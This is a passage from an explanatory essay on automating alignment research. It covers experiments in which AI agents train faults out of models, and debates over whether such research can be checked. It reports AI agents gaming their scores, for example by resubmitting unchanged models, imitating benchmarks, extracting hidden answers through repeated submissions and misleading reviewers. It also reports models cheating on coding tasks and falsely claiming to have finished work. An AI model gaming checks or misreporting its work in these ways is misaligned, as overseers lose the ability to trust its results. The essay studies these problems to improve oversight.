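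Another reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that companies miss plenty of good ideas, and that models at the time did little serious cheating, so developers probably had no reason to accept MONA's restrictions yet. The second reason has weakened since OpenAI found training tasks that had rewarded break-ins. An overseer who judged each step would probably have objected to taking over a website's machine to change the time on a post, regardless of the final check's result.

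Farquhar hopes that enough people would support a more modest design if they believed it could still give them most of what they wanted, but he calls this a gamble. The case is strongest for work such as research proposals and software, where experts can often see the merit of a step before anyone knows the outcome. It is weaker for a childcare subsidy, because experts who disagree about what such policies do would train an agent to write the proposals they already favour.

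## Dividing a hard goal into checkable parts: AI agents doing alignment research

Restraining a search makes it somewhat weaker. Another approach is to search without restraint, but only on small, measurable parts of a goal that nobody can measure as a whole. A government can't score a childcare subsidy by how children's lives will turn out, but it could search for ways to shorten waiting lists, keep nursery staff longer and reduce paperwork. People would then judge whether these parts together made a good policy.

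Researchers have taken this approach furthest in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It is very hard to check whether a powerful future system is safe, because nobody can safely give it the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Checking whether a small model lies less often on a standard test is much easier. If AI agents can fix many such faults quickly, people might be able to build on those fixes to make a safe system.

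### Ten measurable faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten common faults out of small, openly available models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score, and posted the score to a forum where the other agents could read it and reuse the code.

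The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. If a model scored $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, where 1 is perfect, the training closed this share of the gap:

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another gives a geometric mean of 30 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 50 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

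| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes about them | 60% |
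| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check partly follows Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to hold constant whatever the score leaves out. However, it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so substantial losses could go undetected. An appendix by Chen and colleagues shows that the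 ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

The researchers then ran tests that the agents had not optimised for. The top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults, although for some faults this benchmark was just another part of one the agents already knew. A stricter test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new situations and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The trained models did better in almost all of these audits. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so measuring each fault in several ways seems to have been important.

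### Agents compared with researchers

For comparison, Anthropic collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150.

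Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a score and had no chance to revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, so luck probably inflated it. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models give some protection against this, because luck on one test does not carry over to another.

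The agents' advantage seems to have come more from persistence than from invention. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were based on one technique from earlier research. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

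In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. But because the Petri audit was the target here, it was no longer an independent test, and it covered only the ten faults. The result therefore does not show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general.

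### How agents gamed their scores

Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 experiment with misled raters, also worked on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The study gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small model labels training examples for a larger one and gets many of them wrong. The aim is for the larger model to learn to do well despite the errors. The larger model scores 0 if it does no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

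According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which they had not used to develop it. But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. The team suspects that its simple implementation was part of the reason, and says that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

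The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it chose that answer and ignored the teacher. On programming, where the task was to predict whether code was correct, agents simply ran the code. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by chance. Because the scoring system accepted unlimited submissions, agents also extracted hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

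None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the team tried to block them. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. More worryingly, some shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions. A held-out test can therefore miss a shortcut if the same pattern appears in both sets of questions, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on new datasets.

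The August study had stricter rules. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before it ran. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it had written training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for its fault, and none was the method reported.

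This suggests that cheating did not produce the main results. But the 2.4 per cent figure covers only cheating that the reviewers caught, and the reviewers included Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powered the agents. Chen and colleagues also point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select its evidence more carefully.

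### From fixed faults to a safe system

Three months before the August study, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that successes like these could still end in catastrophe (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). They focus on the step after the research, when somebody has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment, and leave aside the possibility that agents deliberately sabotage their research. The assessment is an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing a hidden goal.

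A crisp task, in their terms, has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, but it may still be easy to supervise. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down a rule for deciding. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

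Raising a score on a deception benchmark is a crisp task, but working out what the higher score implies about the honesty of a much more capable system is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They chose measurable faults partly so that they could judge a fix by a benchmark rather than rely on a fallible person, and they note that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

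Tasks that look well defined also involve fuzzy judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Each choice may seem minor, but together they determine what the test can detect.

Human scientists make poor judgements too. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. But if a safety assessment is overconfident, developers could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

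### Why errors could escape review

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers would find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. One is that training an agent on reviewers' approval might remove only the errors they can recognise. If an agent's early work contained 100 errors and reviewers could recognise 90, training might remove those 90 and leave the other ten. The work would be much better, but reviewers would find nothing wrong with it and conclude that it was perfect.

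AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, solutions for very capable systems may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow. Agents might also begin to design the measures that other agents optimise, so a flaw in one measure would spread through all the research that used it. And agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.

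The evidence for this is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29 per cent of samples. Evaluators caught those cases, so the tests show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it. The experiment in which training made raters approve more wrong answers is more relevant, but nobody has measured whether experts miss more errors in AI research than in human research of similar difficulty.

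### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment could be wrong even if every paper behind it were sound. Suppose that ten papers each give evidence that a system is safe, and that each doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

Someone who began by thinking the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 0.1 per cent.

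But the papers may all rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how a model's character forms. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is false, in which case the experiments would give favourable results whether or not the system was safe. Suppose also that a safe system always produces favourable results. If the assumption is true, an unsafe system has a one in two chance of passing each experiment. Its chance of passing all ten is then

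$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024} + 0.1 \approx 0.101.$$

A safe system is certain to pass, so the evidence multiplies the odds of safety by $1/0.101$, or about 10. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 9 per cent, over 90 times the estimate based on treating the papers as independent.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help. However many there were, the factor could never rise above 10, because there would still be a one in ten chance that they all show nothing. Investigating the assumption would help much more. If researchers reduced the doubt about it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the original ten papers would multiply the odds by about 91. This matters for automated research because agents make it easy to produce more papers but do not necessarily make it easier to find out what those papers have in common.

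Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because agents may share the same parameters, training data and reward model. In the August study, Claude models invented the methods, approved the code, and both conducted and judged the Petri audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could affect several checks at once. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they differ more from one another than copies of one model do. Using models from several companies should reduce the correlation, but would not remove it if those models had learned from much of the same text.

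Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may be unknown, and which papers would fail together can change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

This disagreement goes back to at least 2022, when Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. Leike, who later worked on the weak-to-strong study, pointed to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions to accept or reject.

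That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 62.5 per cent of them. Two committees can also agree because they make the same mistake. Leike argues more convincingly that human research would also be stuck if checking work were no easier than producing it. Anyone who found a solution could not convince others that it worked, so everyone would have to discover it for themselves.

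Leike himself mentioned exceptions, such as work designed to deceive and code that reviewers are afraid to run. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he proposed that AI assistants could point out flaws for people to confirm, so that people and assistants together could supervise harder tasks. He said he did not know how to tell when a task had become too hard for an assistant to be trusted. He was also unsure whether society has a good way to work out which economic policies are good.

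Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that a powerful AI's output takes effect through a vast and poorly understood world, so people cannot judge the effects by inspecting the output. He also argued that any output people could safely check would be too weak to save the world from dangerous AI. He wrote that science might solve alignment given a century and unlimited attempts, but he expected that people would have to get it right on the first critical attempt.

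Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this view of checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also rejected the idea that safety requires one decisive act. He argued that AI systems could make many smaller contributions, each of which people might be able to check, well before any system could overpower humanity. But he agreed that because people could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, they would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of real-world feedback for some of the most important questions.

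Anthropic's studies support Leike and Christiano on research at today's level. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. The studies do not test Yudkowsky's claim, which is about outputs much more powerful than a better way to train a small model. The two sides also partly mean different kinds of checking. Confirming that a training method raises a score can be easy even when it is very hard to foresee what will happen when developers use the method on a system more capable than they are.

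### Starting with the research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position and sorts research by how people judge it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. What he calls normal science, which includes most of biology and physics, requires people to judge what an experiment means, but further experiments can correct their mistakes. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, depends mainly on people thinking hard and has a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

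Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to check it reasonably well. He would automate that part first. AI agents could then run an enormous number of experiments on how to supervise AI, detect scheming and predict how models will behave on unfamiliar tasks, and people could use the results to help automate the more conceptual research.

He adds that people rarely judge work only by looking at it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because it seems unlikely that Bob could invent it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. The same point weakens Leike's argument from human research, because researchers usually have good reason to think their colleagues are trying to do honest work. With AI, they would have to gather evidence of honest intent by studying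 how models behave and what happens inside them.

Carlsmith's goal is more modest than the one Yudkowsky considers impossible. He wants AI that matches the best human researchers, not a superintelligence whose work nobody could understand. He warns that failures of evaluation, scheming or lack of time could each still defeat the plan. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that alignment research may always be harder to automate than research on making AI more capable, however much effort goes into it, because capabilities research can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement. Chen and colleagues worry that serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments on those faults much slower.

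According to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading. Leike expected automated research to arrive through many small improvements, but thought that fuzzy tasks, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, might become the bottleneck. Bowkis and colleagues also locate the difficulty in fuzzy tasks, but they and Leike disagree about how dangerous it is.

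### Two remedies and how to test them

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One is generalisation, which means training an agent on an easier task and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would also become good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers can check the predictions, but they can't score the design unless they already know how to tell a good experiment from a bad one.

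Relying on generalisation would therefore require either a theory good enough to predict when skills carry over, or a better way to judge the harder task. Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence in stages, for example by training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that researchers can still mark. Success would give them some reason to trust the model on problems too hard to mark, unless it behaved well only because it knew they could check. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier research, but the failure to get a clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that such methods do not always transfer even between crisp tasks.

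The other remedy is scalable oversight, which includes debate and other methods that divide a difficult judgement into easier ones. This helps if people judge the parts more accurately than they would have judged the whole. But some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Someone also has to combine the answers. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step either holds or fails, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues think that no existing method combines such estimates well.

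Researchers need hard tasks with known answers to find out whether an oversight method works. Non-experts could use the method to judge work in a field they don't understand, and experts could then grade their judgments. Agents could also try to continue research projects that finished after their training data ended, and their results could be compared with the real ones. In a more adversarial test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use its own agents to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the separate problem of correlated evidence directly, by asking agents to forecast sets of events whose outcomes depend on one another.

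They also suggest reducing how much evidence people have to combine. One agent would study a large body of research and produce a few new results that captured as much of it as possible. A second agent would see only these results and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score for the results. People could then examine a handful of results carefully instead of skimming thousands. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, results that let the second agent predict their conclusions perfectly would probably share it too.

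These tests all use cases where the truth is known or soon will be, so applying their results to a system more capable than any expert is itself a generalisation. The tests would still be worth running, because a method that fails them should not be trusted where the answers are unknown.
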